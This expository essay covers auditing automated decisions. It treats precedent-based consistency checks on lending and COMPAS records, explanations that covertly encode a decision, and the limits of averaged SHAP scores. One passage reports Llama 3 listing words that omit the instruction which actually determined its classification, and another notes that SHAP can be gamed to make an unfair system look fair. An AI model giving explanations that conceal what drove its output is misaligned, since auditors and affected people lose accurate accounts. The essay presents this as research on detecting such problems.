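Horty's result model uses only the factors and the outcome. In the summary by Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2025), in *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models*, a new case must come out like a precedent if it has all the factors that supported the precedent's outcome, perhaps with more, and no opposing factors that the precedent lacked. For an approved precedent p and a new case n, the two conditions are

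for(p) ⊆ for(n) and against(n) ⊆ against(p)

where "for" and "against" stand for the factors on each side and ⊆ means that the first set lies within the second. For a refused precedent the two sides swap places. Lawyers call this a fortiori reasoning: if the weaker application succeeded, the stronger one must succeed too.

Suppose the lender's file contains two applicants, Farah and George, who both have a steady job and high debt. The lender approved Farah, who also has a missed payment, and refused George, who also has a long credit history. George's application is stronger in both respects in which they differ, so approving Farah required approving him. Equally, if George's debt was enough to refuse him despite his job and credit history, it was enough to refuse Farah, who had less in her favour and more against her.

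These two decisions conflict whatever letters the lender sent, and they leave later applicants without an answer. An applicant with all four factors is at least as strong as Farah, so the lender must approve, but also at least as weak as George, so the lender must refuse. Di Florio and colleagues describe two conflicting trade-secret cases with the same structure.

Measuring each applicant's distance from Farah would not have revealed the problem. George differs from her in two factors, and so does an applicant with a steady job, a long history, high debt, a missed payment and a recent bankruptcy. A nearest-neighbour model that counted differences would therefore put both equally close to Farah, but her approval requires the lender to approve George and does not require it to approve the other applicant.

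### What a stated reason adds

Horty's reason model also records the factors that the decision maker cited. *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases* (Canavotto, 2022) explains the model as a ranking. When a decision maker cites a reason, that reason ranks above all the opposing factors in the case taken together. It also ranks above any smaller group of those factors, as does any longer list of factors that includes the reason. A later decision may not reverse a ranking already in the file.

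For example, suppose a lender's new file contains one decision. The lender approved Hana, who has a steady job, a long credit history and high debt, "for the steady job". Ivan then applies with a steady job and high debt but no long credit history.

Under the result model, Hana's approval doesn't help Ivan. He lacks one of the two factors that supported her, so his application isn't at least as strong as hers, and the lender may refuse him. Under the reason model, the letter to Hana commits the lender to ranking a steady job above high debt. Refusing Ivan would reverse that ranking, because the only factor the lender could cite against him is his high debt. The lender must therefore approve him.

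The reason has limits, however. Judith has a steady job, high debt and a missed payment. Hana had no missed payment, so her case does not establish that a steady job outweighs one. The lender may therefore refuse Judith if it cites the missed payment, but not for high debt alone. The reason model thus constrains both the lender's decision and its written reason, and it requires an exception to rest on a real difference between the new case and the earlier one.

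These rankings make Schauer's "presumptive" commitment precise and settle the dispute between Anna and Daniel. If long employment counts for approval and low income counts against it, the lender's letter to Anna shows that it ranked her low income above whatever she had in her favour. Daniel had eleven years with one employer, and the lender cited this when it approved him, so it did not reverse that ranking, provided that Anna had no such record. Elena, with a low income and fourteen years in the same job, can now rely on Daniel's letter. The lender must approve her too, unless something else counts against her.

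A provider can make a stated reason constrain fewer later decisions by citing more factors in it. If Hana's letter had cited both her job and her credit history, it would have shown only that the two together outweigh high debt, and it would not have helped Ivan. *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers* (Liu, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) treats the result model as the special case in which every decision cites all the factors in its favour. A lender that wants more freedom in later decisions has a motive to write longer letters, and an applicant may well find them more informative.

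### Checking a record of decisions

An auditor can use these models to check whether a whole record is consistent, meaning that no two decisions in it imply opposite rankings. Dasgupta and colleagues measure a different kind of consistency, expressed as a probability. The direct check compares every possible set of favourable factors with every possible set of opposing ones, which comes to about a trillion pairs with 20 factors on each side. Canavotto's shortcut compares only the reasons that the decisions cited. An approval and a refusal conflict exactly when each applicant also had all the factors cited in the other's letter. For example, if the lender approves Hana for her steady job and refuses Ivan for his high debt, the decisions conflict if Hana also had high debt and Ivan also had a steady job. A record of 600 approvals and 400 refusals contains 240,000 such pairs, which a computer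 can check quickly using only the letters and the files.

Liu and colleagues prove that a record of decisions and reasons is consistent if and only if some classifier could match all of it while respecting the direction of every factor. Adding a favourable factor, or removing an opposing one, would never turn that classifier's approval into a refusal. The classifier may leave some combinations of factors undecided. A consistent record therefore shows that the lender could have been following such a rule. But many such rules usually fit the same record and give different results in cases that no precedent settles, and the record can't show that the lender's network contains any of them.

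A consistent record does not show that the reasons are faithful, either. A program that writes the letters afterwards could search the file and pick reasons that avoid a conflict. An auditor who may query the network can test the reasons more directly. Liu and colleagues translate each reason into a claim about a hypothetical case that keeps the cited factors and all the opposing ones but drops every other favourable factor. Hana's letter implies that her steady job would have been enough for approval without her long credit history. The auditor can check this by submitting a counterfactual input, a copy of her application with a short history. If the network refuses it, the letter's implied claim is false.

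Van Woerkom and colleagues carried out a real audit of this kind in *A Case-Based-Reasoning Analysis of the COMPAS Dataset* (2024). COMPAS is a commercial program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had obtained its scores for more than 11,000 people in Broward County, Florida. The scores come without reasons, so the audit used the result model, in a version where factors and outcomes can take ordered values. Suppose a 30-year-old woman with one earlier offence has a risk score of 5, and a 20-year-old man with four has a score of 8. A 25-year-old woman with two offences lies between them on every factor, so her score should be between 5 and 8.

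Using their own choice of which way each factor counts, van Woerkom and colleagues found that only 0% to 7% of the risk scores were consistent with the rest, depending on the type of risk and the scale. They do not conclude that COMPAS is erratic. Its developers say it computes scores as weighted sums of several inputs, which should respect the direction of each factor, but ProPublica never received some of those inputs. For example, a score of 4 for the 25-year-old would seem to contradict the file until the auditor learned that the 30-year-old had a serious drug problem and she did not.

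COMPAS also recommends a level of supervision from 1 to 4, based mainly on risk scores that the dataset does contain. The audit found 84% of these recommendations consistent when it used the raw scores and 100% when it used the same scores grouped into ten bands. This rise should not have been possible, because grouping can hide a difference between two people but should never reverse their order. The cause was an error in the data. One man with a raw score of 0.11 was in band 8, while another with a higher score of 0.14 was in band 7. Van Woerkom and colleagues could not establish how this happened, and they found no mention of it in earlier work, although researchers had studied the dataset for years.

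### When the record contradicts itself

Few large records will be perfectly consistent. Under Horty's original definition, a single conflict would rule out every later decision, because none could make the record consistent again. Canavotto develops a remedy that Horty had suggested, which allows decisions based on an inconsistent record as long as they add no new conflict.

Suppose the lender approved Hana for her steady job and then refused Judith for high debt alone. The record is now inconsistent, because Hana's case ranks a steady job above high debt and Judith's ranks high debt above a steady job. Karl applies with all four factors: a steady job, a long credit history, high debt and a missed payment. The lender may not refuse him for high debt alone. That would rank high debt above a steady job and a long history combined, which contradicts Hana's case and goes further than Judith's.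 It may refuse him for high debt and the missed payment together. It may also approve him for his job and history together, but not for his job alone. Canavotto proves that at least one decision is always permissible, however inconsistent the record, and that the number of comparisons needed to check a decision grows only in proportion to the number of cases.

This remedy prevents new conflicts but leaves existing ones in place. If Ivan applies now, with only a steady job and high debt, the lender may decide either way, because its past decisions already support ranking either factor above the other. A careless lender, with more conflicts in its record, would have more freedom than a careful one, so an auditor should report existing conflicts separately as well as checking that new decisions add none.

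Courts resolve some conflicts between precedents by who decided them and when. In *When Precedents Clash* (2024), Di Florio and colleagues formalise two ways in which a precedent stops binding. A court with the power to do so may overrule it, or the judges may have decided it in ignorance of a precedent that bound them. If the remaining precedents conflict, the later decision of the higher court prevails. A lender could do something similar by giving a review panel authority over its automated decisions. Without a panel, all the decisions come from one network and have equal rank, so only their dates could settle a conflict. If the latest decision prevailed, a new mistake by the network would override every earlier decision that conflicted with it.

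### Explaining a classifier by its precedents

In several recent projects, researchers treat a classifier's training examples as decided cases. Van Woerkom and colleagues describe two applications of Horty's theory. Prakken and Ratsma use it to explain a classifier's output by citing training examples, and Odekerken and others use it in a system that helps people make decisions. These projects use the result model, because a training example has an outcome but no stated reason. Their explanations can therefore bind a provider only in the weaker of Horty's two senses. A system can also decide new cases directly from precedents. In *Technical Report on the Learning of Case Relevance in Case-Based Reasoning*, Paulino-Passos and Toni (2023) represent past cases as arguments, which can attack one another when their outcomes disagree. On two legal datasets, their system predicted about as well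 as decision trees and used a more compact representation.

The approach assumes that the examples are like decisions that ought to be consistent with one another, and many aren't. In *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*, van Woerkom and colleagues examined whether people in the COMPAS data had reoffended, rather than the program's scores. Only 8% of the 5,873 cases were consistent. A few unusual people caused most of the inconsistency. One was a 49-year-old woman with no earlier offences who did reoffend. Nearly everyone else looked riskier than she did, so her case alone contradicted those of 2,296 people who had not reoffended. As van Woerkom and colleagues remark, her offence sets no precedent that anyone else will follow. An explanation that cited her case as a precedent would treat a chance outcome as a decision that should bind later cases.

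They then kept only age and number of earlier offences and replaced the real outcomes with the verdicts of a short rule. The rule predicts reoffending for anyone aged 18 to 20, for anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. The record became fully consistent, and six cases determined all the others in it. Two of them determine the whole low-risk group: a 21-year-old with one earlier offence and a 24-year-old with three. Everyone who is low-risk under the rule is at least as old as one of these two people and has no more earlier offences than that person. The other four cases determine almost all of the high-risk group. They leave undecided anyone over 75 with four or more offences, and anyone aged 69 to 75 with exactly four. If all ages above 100 count as one value, adding a case with that age and four offences decides these remaining people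 too.

Decided cases can therefore take the place of a rule when the rule respects the direction of every factor. The lender's small decision tree does, and three cases could replace it if incomes are in whole dollars and debt shares in whole percentages. Approving an applicant who earns $25,000 and spends 40% of it on debt requires approving everyone who earns at least as much and spends no larger a share on debt. Refusing an applicant who earns $24,999 and has no debt requires refusing everyone who earns less than $25,000. Refusing an applicant who has the highest income on file and spends 41% of it on debt requires refusing everyone up to that income who spends at least that share. These three borderline files are as easy to read as the rule. The lender's network might need thousands of such cases, and if a higher income ever lowered an applicant's chances, no collection of cases would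 be both complete and consistent.

### Agreeing on the factors, and escaping them

All of this depends on people agreeing which facts are factors and which side each one favours. In the COMPAS audit, the supervision levels were 100% consistent by banded scores when van Woerkom and colleagues set the directions by hand. When they let a linear regression choose the directions for the same data and recommendations, the figure fell to 22%. A provider and an auditor who disagreed about one direction could reach opposite verdicts on the same file, so they need to agree on the directions before either runs the check.

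Some facts count for a decision in one case and against it in another. Van Woerkom and colleagues repeat an example from Prakken and Sartor in which rain and heat may each be a reason not to go jogging, but together are a reason to go. Particularists think many moral reasons change direction like this. The small car loan also does, since it helps one applicant and hurts another. The models can accommodate such a loan only if someone splits it into two factors, "first sign of reliable repayment" and "further debt", and decides which of them each applicant has. That person then makes much of the judgement before the formal comparison begins.

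Even when the factors are agreed, a decision maker can distinguish a precedent by pointing to a relevant difference and declining to follow it. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) considers a set of 26 legal factors, which allows 2²⁶, or about 67 million, different cases. Under the result model, a new case will nearly always differ from the precedents in some factor that frees the court from following them. The reason model helps by disregarding favourable factors that the earlier court did not cite, but it still frees the court whenever a new opposing factor appears. A lender with several hundred inputs could find such a factor for almost any applicant. An auditor can insist on a closed list of factors, so that the lender must announce a new one before citing it, but a long list would still give the lender many ways to distinguish a precedent.

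*Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* addresses this problem by breaking each case into smaller questions and applying precedent to each one separately. A question that depends on two factors has only four possible cases, and fewer than 150 precedents would settle every question in the analysis, even under the result model. A lender could ask first whether an applicant can afford the repayments and then whether the applicant has repaid reliably before. With three factors per question, each question has eight possible cases, and the two answers can be combined in four ways. That makes 20 cases in all, compared with 64 for the six factors together. However, the lender would have to record an answer to each question, and its network goes directly from several hundred inputs to a single score.

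## Can the choice of features hide the reason for a decision?

A lender whose network produces only a single score can tell each applicant which few facts affected it most. To make sure those facts produced the decision, the lender could show the deciding network only those facts. The beer-review system of Lei and colleagues works this way, but the network that picks the words still receives the whole review. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, imagine a system that picks a full stop whenever its prediction is positive and a comma whenever it is negative. Anyone who knew the code could recover the prediction from the punctuation. The prediction would depend on the selected text, but that text would not explain why the prediction was positive or negative.

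### A selector and a predictor

In instance-wise feature selection, a network called the selector receives the whole case and picks a few features, and a network called the predictor produces an output from those features. *Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) introduced the technique to explain an existing model, so its predictor is trained to reproduce that model's output. The paper's method, L2X, trains one selector for all cases, which can then explain a new case in a single step, whereas LIME and SHAP may have to query the model thousands of times.

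L2X looks for the features that are most informative about the output. If Y is the output and X_S stands for the selected features, the aim is to

maximise I(X_S; Y), where the selector chooses S after seeing the whole case

The quantity I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero if the two are unrelated. Calculating it directly is impractical for a complicated model, so L2X trains a predictor Q and adjusts both networks together to maximise

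the average of log Q(Y | X_S)

This average rises as the predictor gives the right output a higher probability. The user sets the number of features to select in advance, and L2X replaces the unselected features with zeros before the case reaches the predictor.

INVASE, which Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar published in 2019, lets the number of features vary from case to case but charges a price λ for each one. Leaving out a term that only steadies the training, its objective is to maximise

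the average of [ log Q(Y | X_S) − λ × (number of features selected) ]

An extra feature that raises the probability of the right output from 80% to 90% adds about 0.12 to the logarithm of that probability, so it is worth selecting if the penalty for adding it is 0.10 but not if it is 0.15. INVASE also trains its selector and predictor together.

### How a choice becomes a signal

Both objectives reward accurate prediction from everything the predictor receives, including the pattern of zeros. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) trained L2X on 784-pixel images of handwritten digits and allowed it to select one pixel per image. The predictor named the right digit 96.0% of the time, although the selected pixel could be a black one in the background. The selector had in effect classified the image itself and encoded the answer in its choice of pixel. A model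 trained separately, without this code, was right only 11.4% of the time when given the selected pixel's brightness and position, about the same as guessing among ten digits.

The training objective itself can produce this behavior. Jethani and colleagues prove that if the features fully determine the output, and there are at least as many features as possible outputs, the best solution to an objective like INVASE's never selects more than one feature. Selecting one pixel out of 784 can encode 784 messages, and selecting none can encode one more. Where the output is uncertain, different combinations of features can stand for different probabilities. A lender with several hundred inputs and only two outcomes has far more combinations than it needs. It could cite time at the current address in every refusal letter and the number of phone contracts in every approval letter, and each letter would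 state a true fact about the applicant.

A selector can also choose relevant features and leave out an essential one. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting which patients with chest pain will die. Troponin is a substance in the blood that indicates heart injury. If a patient's troponin is abnormal, a heart scan helps with the prediction, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may help more. A selector can pick the right image for each patient and leave out the troponin result, because the choice of image already gives the predictor that information. Later work calls an input like troponin a switch feature. In three simulated datasets where such a feature mattered in every case, L2X selected it in 24% to 62% of cases and INVASE in 38% to 47%. A doctor shown only the scan would probably accept it as a sensible reason and not learn that a blood test had determined which image was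 selected.

The same danger exists when a network produces a small formula for each case, as in the per-case linear models of Kadra and colleagues. Jethani and colleagues point out that a network could use the formula's weights to encode an answer it had already computed.

### What counts as encoding

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, gave the first general definition of the problem. An explanation that cites an income of $22,000 conveys the applicant's income and also the fact that the selector chose to cite income. The explanation encodes if that second fact says something more about the output once the income is known. Write v for the cited features, a for their values and y for the output. A method of explanation encodes if, for some share of the cases it explains,

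P( y | features v have values a, and the selector picked v ) ≠ P( y | features v have values a )

The output can be either the true outcome in the data or a model's decision, and an auditor would use the decision.

An explanation can leave out a feature that affected the selection without encoding. Boris's letter cites only his debt payments, which take 48% of his income, although the lender's small tree tested his income first. Some other applicants with the same debt share have low incomes, and their letters cite income instead. But the tree refuses everyone who spends 48% of their income on debt, so knowing which fact the letter cites doesn't help predict the decision. An explanation that always cites the same features doesn't encode either, because the choice carries no information about the applicant.

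Puli and colleagues work through an example with three coin flips, A, B and C, each equal to 0 or 1. If C is 1, the output copies A with probability 0.9. If C is 0, it copies B with probability 0.9. The explanation cites A when C is 1 and B when C is 0, and it never cites C. Suppose an explanation reads "A = 1". Among all cases where A is 1, half have C = 1, and their output is 1 with probability 0.9. In the other half the output follows B, which has nothing to do with A, so it is 1 with probability 0.5:

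P( y = 1 | A = 1 ) = ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.7

P( y = 1 | A = 1, and the explanation cites A ) = 0.9

Guo and Spiess's two kinds of reader would disagree about this explanation. A reader who takes the fact at face value would put the chance at 0.7, while one who considers why the algorithm picked that fact would put it at 0.9. The difference comes entirely from C, which neither reader can see.

If the output is the system's decision, these figures are also the explanation's sufficiency and consistency. For a case with output 1, sufficiency is 0.7 because the explanation applies to every case where A is 1. Consistency is 0.9 because it counts only the cases that received the same explanation. When there are two possible decisions, a difference between an explanation's sufficiency and consistency means that it encodes. By this standard, the habitat labeller in the earlier example encodes a little,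 since the zebra explanation had a consistency of 0.9 and a sufficiency of 0.8.

### Three forms

Encoding takes three forms, which differ in how closely the cited features relate to the output. In position-based encoding, they are unrelated to it. Puli and colleagues imagine a system that distinguishes bacterial pneumonia from a common cold. Its explanation cites the patient's height if the whole record indicates pneumonia, and hair colour otherwise. Suppose 100 patients have the same height and hair colour, and the system diagnoses pneumonia in 50 of them and a cold in the rest. Patients whose explanations cite the same feature all have the same diagnosis, so consistency is a perfect 1.0. But all 100 patients share both features and only half have each diagnosis, so sufficiency is 0.5. An auditor who measured only consistency would not detect the encoding.

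Prediction-based encoding cites the features that, on their own, make the output look most likely. Suppose a film review says that the reviewer's day was terrible and the film was not great. A system can classify the review as negative because of "not great" but cite "terrible", which describes the day, because reviews containing that word are more often negative. If the film had been good, the system would have cited a different word, so the choice of "terrible" reveals the classification. A lender would do the same if it refused someone for a short credit history but cited their postcode because applicants from there are refused more often than applicants with short histories.

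In marginal encoding, the cited features do produce the output, but the explanation omits the input that made them relevant. The three coins and the troponin case are both examples. This kind of encoding is perhaps the hardest to notice, because each explanation passes a check of whether the cited fact mattered. Puli and colleagues also construct a network whose attention weights encode in this way, with a third input determining which of two others gets the highest weight.

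### Which tests detect it

Researchers often score selected features by how well a model can predict the output with or without them. Puli and colleagues examined three such tests and proposed a fourth.

ROAR hides the cited features, trains a new model on the rest and gives the explanation a high score if the new model does badly. This test fails for the three coins. The explanation cites A when the output follows A, and B when it follows B, so the new model sees C and the other coin but never the one the output follows. It can only guess, and the explanation gets the best possible score even though it conceals C. FRESH, as Puli and colleagues describe it, deletes the cited features instead of masking them and fails for the same reason. Jethani and colleagues also object to ROAR because a model trained on masked cases can learn the selector's code from the mask.

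Jethani and colleagues designed EVAL-X to avoid this. It trains an evaluator on cases where each feature is independently hidden with 50% probability. The evaluator can't infer the output from which features are hidden, so it has to learn from the values that remain. It then predicts the output from the features an explanation cites. The score is the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the right output, so scores closer to zero are better. In the three-coin example, an explanation that cites C together with A or B, whichever C points to, scores −0.33. Citing only the coin C points to scores −0.44. Always citing A scores −0.61, and always citing C scores −0.69, which is no better than guessing.

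Puli and colleagues prove that an explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score never encodes. They call this weak detection because the result doesn't cover explanations with lower scores. If the explanation may cite only one coin, it cannot score −0.33, and the encoding explanation scores better than both of the others. A provider that keeps its explanations short and picks the ones with the best EVAL-X score could therefore choose explanations that encode. Hsia and colleagues found that explanations built only from the predicted label can score well on EVAL-X. They measured accuracy and a similar ranking score instead of the average logarithm, and Puli and colleagues report that several encoding explanations tie for the best score on such measures.

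The fourth test, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X score:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × (information that the selection adds about the output)

The quantity in brackets is the mutual information between the output and the fact of selection, given the cited values. It is zero exactly when the explanation does not encode, and about 0.10 for the explanation that conceals C. Puli and colleagues set α to 20 in their experiments, which would lower this explanation's score from −0.44 to about −2.5. An explanation that doesn't encode never scores worse than a guess based on how common each output is. With two equally common outputs, that guess scores −0.69, so any lower score is a sign of encoding.

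They tried three of the tests on images made of four panels, with colours on the left and photographs of animals on the right. If the colour was blue, the correct label was the animal in the top photograph, and if it was red, the animal in the bottom one. The scores below are higher for better explanations:

| What the explanation cites | Does it encode? | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
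| The colour and the photograph it points to | No | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the bottom photograph | No | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| One of the colour panels, depending on the answer | Yes, by position | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |
| The panel that best suggests the answer by itself | Yes, by prediction | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| The photograph the colour points to, without the colour | Yes, marginally | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |

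ROAR gives two of the encoding explanations the same score as the complete explanation. EVAL-X ranks the complete explanation first but ranks those same two above the bottom photograph. Only STRIPE-X ranks all three encoding explanations last.

STRIPE-X is harder to rely on outside such experiments. Both parts of the score come from trained models, and Puli and colleagues show that a badly trained evaluator can give a worthless explanation a perfect score. A high α magnifies errors in the penalty, which can give a bad score to an explanation that doesn't encode, while a low α can leave encoding undetected. The researchers could tell that an α of 20 worked because they already knew which explanations encoded, which an auditor of a real lender would not know. A good score also doesn't make an explanation useful, since an explanation that cited hair colour for every patient would never encode.

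### When a language model picks the words

Puli and colleagues then used STRIPE-X on explanations from Llama 3, a language model. They generated 10,000 short film reviews, each with one adjective for the reviewer's day and one for the film. Half of the possible reviews ended by telling the reader to swap the two adjectives. The model's task was to classify whether the opinion of the film was positive and to list the words that mattered. For a review with a resplendent day and a hollow film, it listed only "hollow", but when the swap instruction was added, it listed only "resplendent".

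More than 70% of the reviews followed this pattern. The model picked the adjective that described the film but left out the sentence that determined which adjective to use. This is marginal encoding, and the explanations scored −2.78 on STRIPE-X, well below −0.69. The prompt contained an instruction to include all the words the model looked at, but also a request for as few words as possible, which may have encouraged the omission. Puli and colleagues suggest that a better prompt or further training might help. The experiment covers one model and artificial reviews, so the 70% does not show how often other models encode.

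The test also requires a list of selected words. An explanation in full sentences has no fixed set of features to compare, and its wording could give away the decision. For example, an applicant who reads "unfortunately" at the start of a letter learns the outcome before reading any facts about themselves. Puli and colleagues leave extending the test to free text for future work.

### Attempts at a remedy

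One remedy is to train the selector and predictor separately, so that they don't learn a code together. REAL-X, from Jethani and colleagues, trains its predictor on inputs with randomly hidden features, as EVAL-X does, and fits the selector to that predictor. The predictor never learns from the selector's choices, so it cannot pick up a code. On the handwritten digits, EVAL-X identified the right digit 86.7% of the time from the features REAL-X selected, compared with 50.3% for INVASE and 11.4% for L2X. This comparison somewhat favours REAL-X, because its predictor is trained in the same way as EVAL-X. Better evidence comes from two radiologists who ranked the explanations of four methods for 50 chest X-rays. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the next best method had 2.29.

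REAL-X also found the switch feature in every case in the simulated datasets, where it could select as many features as it needed. When Puli and colleagues limited it to one feature, it encoded. Its explanations matched the marginal form in at least 80% of cases in their simulations and for every dog and cat image. This does not require hidden communication between the networks. If a selector can select only one coin, its best choice is A or B depending on C, even when the predictor has no information about C.

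Senetaire, Garreau and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability as statistical inference*, point to another weakness of REAL-X. Its predictor must give good answers for every possible combination of hidden features, which is difficult to learn, and if it fails, the selector is fitted to the wrong target. They show that L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and the beer-review system all optimise versions of one objective, and they trace much of the methods' problems to the values that replace hidden features. A fixed value such as zero lets the predictor recognise which features are hidden. Their framework, LEX, draws several plausible values for each hidden feature and averages the resulting predictions, which makes hidden features much harder to recognise.

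One test used images with a handwritten digit and a picture of clothing side by side in random order. The digit was the correct label, so any pixel selected from the clothing was a mistake. When the methods selected about 10% of the pixels, the version of LEX that filled the gaps with plausible values chose fewer from the clothing than the versions that filled them with zeros, and its predictions remained accurate.

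The most recent remedy, *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026), combines joint training with random filling. The paper first proves that the usual objective can reward leaving out a real cause. In its example, a café's profit depends on sales of coffee and hot chocolate when the temperature is below 20°C, and on coffee, iced coffee and iced tea when it is warmer. A selector can omit the temperature on every warm day, and the predictor can learn that a missing temperature means a warm day. The predictions are just as accurate, and the selector uses one fewer feature, which the objective rewards. If four days in five are warm, the temperature can be missing from 80% of the explanations without any loss of accuracy.

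Hide&Seek gives each feature a number m between 0 and 1 and passes on a mixture:

value the predictor receives = m × real value + (1 − m) × value drawn at random from other cases

Features with m above 0.5 form the explanation. In simulated datasets whose switch had two equally likely sides, Hide&Seek and REAL-X both included the switch in their explanations in a median of 100% of cases. The figures were about 51% for INVASE and about 58% for L2X, close to the one-half expected from the proof. Ellinson and colleagues calculated that INVASE would have found nearly all the relevant features if it had not missed the switch.

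The guarantee against leaks covers only an idealised version, in which m is always 0 or 1 and each random value fits the features that remain. In practice Hide&Seek draws each value separately, so it could pair an income of $22,000 with a mortgage payment of $9,000 a month. A predictor that detected such impossible combinations could identify which values had been replaced. This didn't seem to happen in the experiments. Even when the features were strongly correlated, Hide&Seek still cited the switch in more than 99% of cases.

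Ellinson and colleagues ran a test close to the lender's situation. They took the records of 30,000 credit card holders, replaced the real outcomes with ones generated by a known formula, and made age the switch. In the three versions with a switch, Hide&Seek found 87%, 96% and 87% of the relevant features, compared with 58%, 80% and 73% for INVASE and 63%, 79% and 48% for REAL-X. But between 28% and 39% of the features Hide&Seek selected were irrelevant, so an applicant could still receive a reason that did not affect the outcome.

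### If the auditor sees only the selected features

It would be troubling if a real lender's network used age to choose which other features to consider. Suppose it uses only debt for applicants under 30 and only income for everyone else, and each applicant's letter cites only the feature used, so no letter mentions age. Among 200 applicants who spend 30% of their income on debt payments, 80 are under 30. The network refuses all 80, and their letters cite debt. The other 120 get letters that cite income, and the network refuses 30 of them.

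An auditor with only the letters sees 80 people refused for the same debt share and nobody approved with that share cited, so consistency is 1.0. The letters of the other 120 don't include how much they spend on debt, so the auditor can't tell that the same reason applies to them. Counting how often age appears in the letters would also be misleading, since a feature that never appears can still affect every decision.

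With the full files, the auditor can calculate sufficiency. The network refused 110 of the 200 applicants with this debt share, so sufficiency is 0.55. The gap between 1.0 and 0.55 shows that the letters leave something out. To find out what, the auditor can look for a feature that separates the 80 applicants whose letters cite debt from the 120 whose letters cite income. Age separates them perfectly here, but so might a feature correlated with age, such as the length of the credit history. If the provider allows queries, the auditor can resubmit one of the 80 applications with only the age changed. If the new letter cites income, age at least partly determines which reason the letter gives.

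The auditor has to make this comparison separately for each explanation, because sufficiency can be above consistency for one and below it for another, and the differences may cancel out in an average. There can also be a switch without a gap, because a switch that changes the letters but not the decisions doesn't count as encoding. Boris's letter from the small tree was an example.

The auditor should also ask whether the provider limits the number of facts in a letter. In the three-coin example, an explanation that cites one coin can score no better than −0.61 without encoding, while one that cites two coins can reach −0.33. If letters were limited to one fact, this lender could not tell a 25-year-old both that debt led to the refusal and that debt counted because of their age.

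## Can many explanations be added up into an account of the system?

A lender that sends 10,000 letters a year gives an auditor more reasons than anyone can read. Even if every letter were complete, and mentioned age whenever age mattered, the auditor would still have to summarize them. Every summary leaves out information, and what it leaves out limits what the auditor can conclude about the lender.

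### Averaging the scores

Suppose each letter comes with an attribution, and a small car loan adds 0.4 to the scores of half the applicants and subtracts 0.4 from the scores of the rest. The average contribution is

½ × 0.4 + ½ × (−0.4) = 0

so the loan seems to play no part. Most people who average attributions therefore ignore the signs, which gives 0.4. But a feature that added 0.4 to every score would also average 0.4, and the auditor could no longer tell that the car loan helps some applicants and hurts others. Rare effects nearly vanish too. A feature that costs one applicant in a hundred 0.4 points has the same average size as one that moves everybody by 0.004, although only the first could ruin someone's application.

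The average of many image explanations may match none of them. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, give the example of a network that recognises ships. It relies on the wheelhouse in some pictures and on the sails or the bow in others. The average explanation highlights the centre of the image.

A feature can have a SHAP score of exactly zero for every case in the data and still affect the output, as Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) prove in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*. Scientists often drop the features whose SHAP scores have the smallest average size, but even an average size of zero doesn't show that a feature is safe to ignore.

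A small invented example shows how. A lender has four equally common kinds of applicant: medium income with low debt, medium income with high debt, low income with medium debt, and high income with medium debt. Its network predicts these chances of repayment, where brackets mark combinations that no applicant has:

| | Low debt | Medium debt | High debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | (80%) | 40% | (80%) |
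| Medium income | 50% | (50%) | 50% |
| High income | (20%) | 60% | (20%) |

Among applicants with medium debt, income alone moves the prediction between 40% and 60%. SHAP scores income by averaging its effect over both orders in which income and debt can be added. For an applicant with high income and medium debt, it starts from the average prediction of 50%. If income comes first, SHAP fixes it at "high" and draws the debt from the other applicants, half of whom have medium debt. The prediction becomes ½ × 60% + ½ × 20% = 40%, so income scores −10 points. If debt comes first, the prediction stays at 50%, and adding income raises it to 60%, so income scores +10. These average to 0. For a low income the two scores are +10 and −10, and for a medium income both are 0, so income scores zero for every applicant.

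The 20% in that calculation comes from a combination of features that no applicant has. The common version of SHAP fills in unknown features without checking whether they fit the known ones, so it queries the network about people who don't exist. The network's outputs for these people can cancel out its real use of income. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' own example, the data lie in a ring, and the function's values off the ring produce the cancellation. A provider could arrange this deliberately, and the paper cites earlier work that used the same gap to make an unfair system look fair.

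Bhattacharjee and colleagues fix this by shuffling each column of the data independently before computing the scores. Each income stays in the income column but is paired with another applicant's debt. In the example, a quarter of the shuffled rows combine a low or high income with a low or high debt. Income scores plus or minus 20 points in those rows and 0 in the others, so the average size of its score rises from 0 to 5 points. They prove that if a feature scores zero on every combination that shuffling could produce, the system doesn't use that feature for any of those combinations, which include the real applicants.

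For averages that are merely small, the guarantee is weaker. Suppose the outputs lie between 0 and 1, there are d features, and a feature's average size on shuffled data is at most ε. Then some function that ignores the feature stays close to the system:

average squared difference < d² × ε

With 10 features and an ε of 0.0001, the bound is 0.01, which corresponds to a typical difference of 10 percentage points. With 300 features, the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.000003, because predicting 0.5 for everyone already has an average squared error of at most 0.25. The bound also averages over shuffled applicants, who may differ greatly from real ones.

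The same result holds for KernelSHAP, the program most people use to approximate SHAP scores, with an extra term for its sampling error. But an auditor can't apply the repair to a file of letters, because it requires explanations for made-up applicants. A large average after shuffling might also reflect only the network's behavior on impossible combinations of feature values, so the repair is much less useful for showing that a feature matters than for showing that it doesn't.

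### Choosing a few cases to read

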